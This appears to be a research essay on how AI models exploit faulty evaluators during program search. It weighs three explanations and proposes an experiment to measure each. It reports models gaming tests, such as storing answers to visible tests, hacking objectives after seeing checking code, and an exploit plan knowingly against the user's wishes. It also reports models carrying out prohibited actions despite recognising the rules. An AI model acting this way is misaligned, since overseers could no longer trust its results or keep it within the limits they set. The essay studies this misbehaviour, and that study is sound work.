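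Even a rate of 0.8% could matter in a long search. If it applied to every task, the chance of at least one exploit in 40 attempts would be about 27%. But 0.8% is an average across 25 scenarios. If all the cheating came from one of them, at a rate of 20%, the chance of at least one exploit in 40 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would be only about 4%. Planning a search therefore requires the rate for the specific task.

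Some models cheat even when they recognise the rules. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counted actions in its evaluations that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. None of the prompts told the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out prohibited actions in security exercises after raising concerns about them. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

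### Three explanations and their predictions

Exploitation might come mainly from faulty evaluators, from selection that keeps exploits found by accident, or from models that aim for a high score. All three explanations can be true of the same case, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should change the number of exploits | What the first exploit should look like |
|---|---|---|
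| The evaluator is faulty | Repairing the flaw | Anything the flaw allows |
| Selection keeps accidents | The number of attempts, and whether the search keeps the best | An ordinary mistake or a harmless-looking edit |
| The model aims at the score | The choice of model, what it knows about the scoring, and penalties for cheating | Code or a stated plan that makes sense only because of the test |

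There is good evidence that exploitation depends on the evaluator. Oved and colleagues used the same model and search methods on every task. The best program failed a later validity check in 22 of 120 runs on a task about serving language models, but never on the two geometry tasks, whose evaluators checked the output properly. The tasks also differed in other ways, but a search can only exploit flaws that the evaluator has. However, faulty evaluators can't explain why models behave so differently in Gray Swan's scenarios.

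The clearest evidence is that selection can favor an exploit once one exists. AIDE discarded a working compiler for a lookup table, and AdaEvolve reported a scheduler that did almost nothing. GenProg's random edits show that a search can find exploits without intent. There is much less evidence that selection leads language models to write exploits in the first place, given the results with Linear and the missing control in Gallego's experiment.

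Several results are consistent with models aiming at the score. A third of Vaid's agents cheated with no example to copy, and Codex stored the answers to the visible tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents hacked their objective more often when they could see the checking code, and o3 recognised, when asked, that its exploit plan went against the user's wishes. Most of Gallego's kernels fit this explanation only in a weaker sense, because the models were writing for cases they knew the evaluator measured, as a human programmer might, and may not have thought of this as cheating.

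Exploitation generally can't be divided into percentages from the evaluator, the model and the search, because their effects multiply. The evaluator determines whether p, the chance that a given candidate is an exploit, can be above zero. The model largely determines the size of p, and the search sets the number of candidates, N, and determines whether an exploit is selected. Suppose a better model reduces p from 0.01 to 0.001. The chance of at least one exploit then falls from 33% to 4% in a search with 40 candidates, but only from almost 100% to 63% in a search with 1,000.

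To measure selection pressure and model tendencies together, researchers need a flaw they know about in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable exploits in command-line tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. Researchers could run several models on such tasks, once with a search that keeps the best candidate and once with a search that keeps one at random. The random search would show how often each model exploits the flaw without selection, and the difference between the two searches would show how much selection adds.
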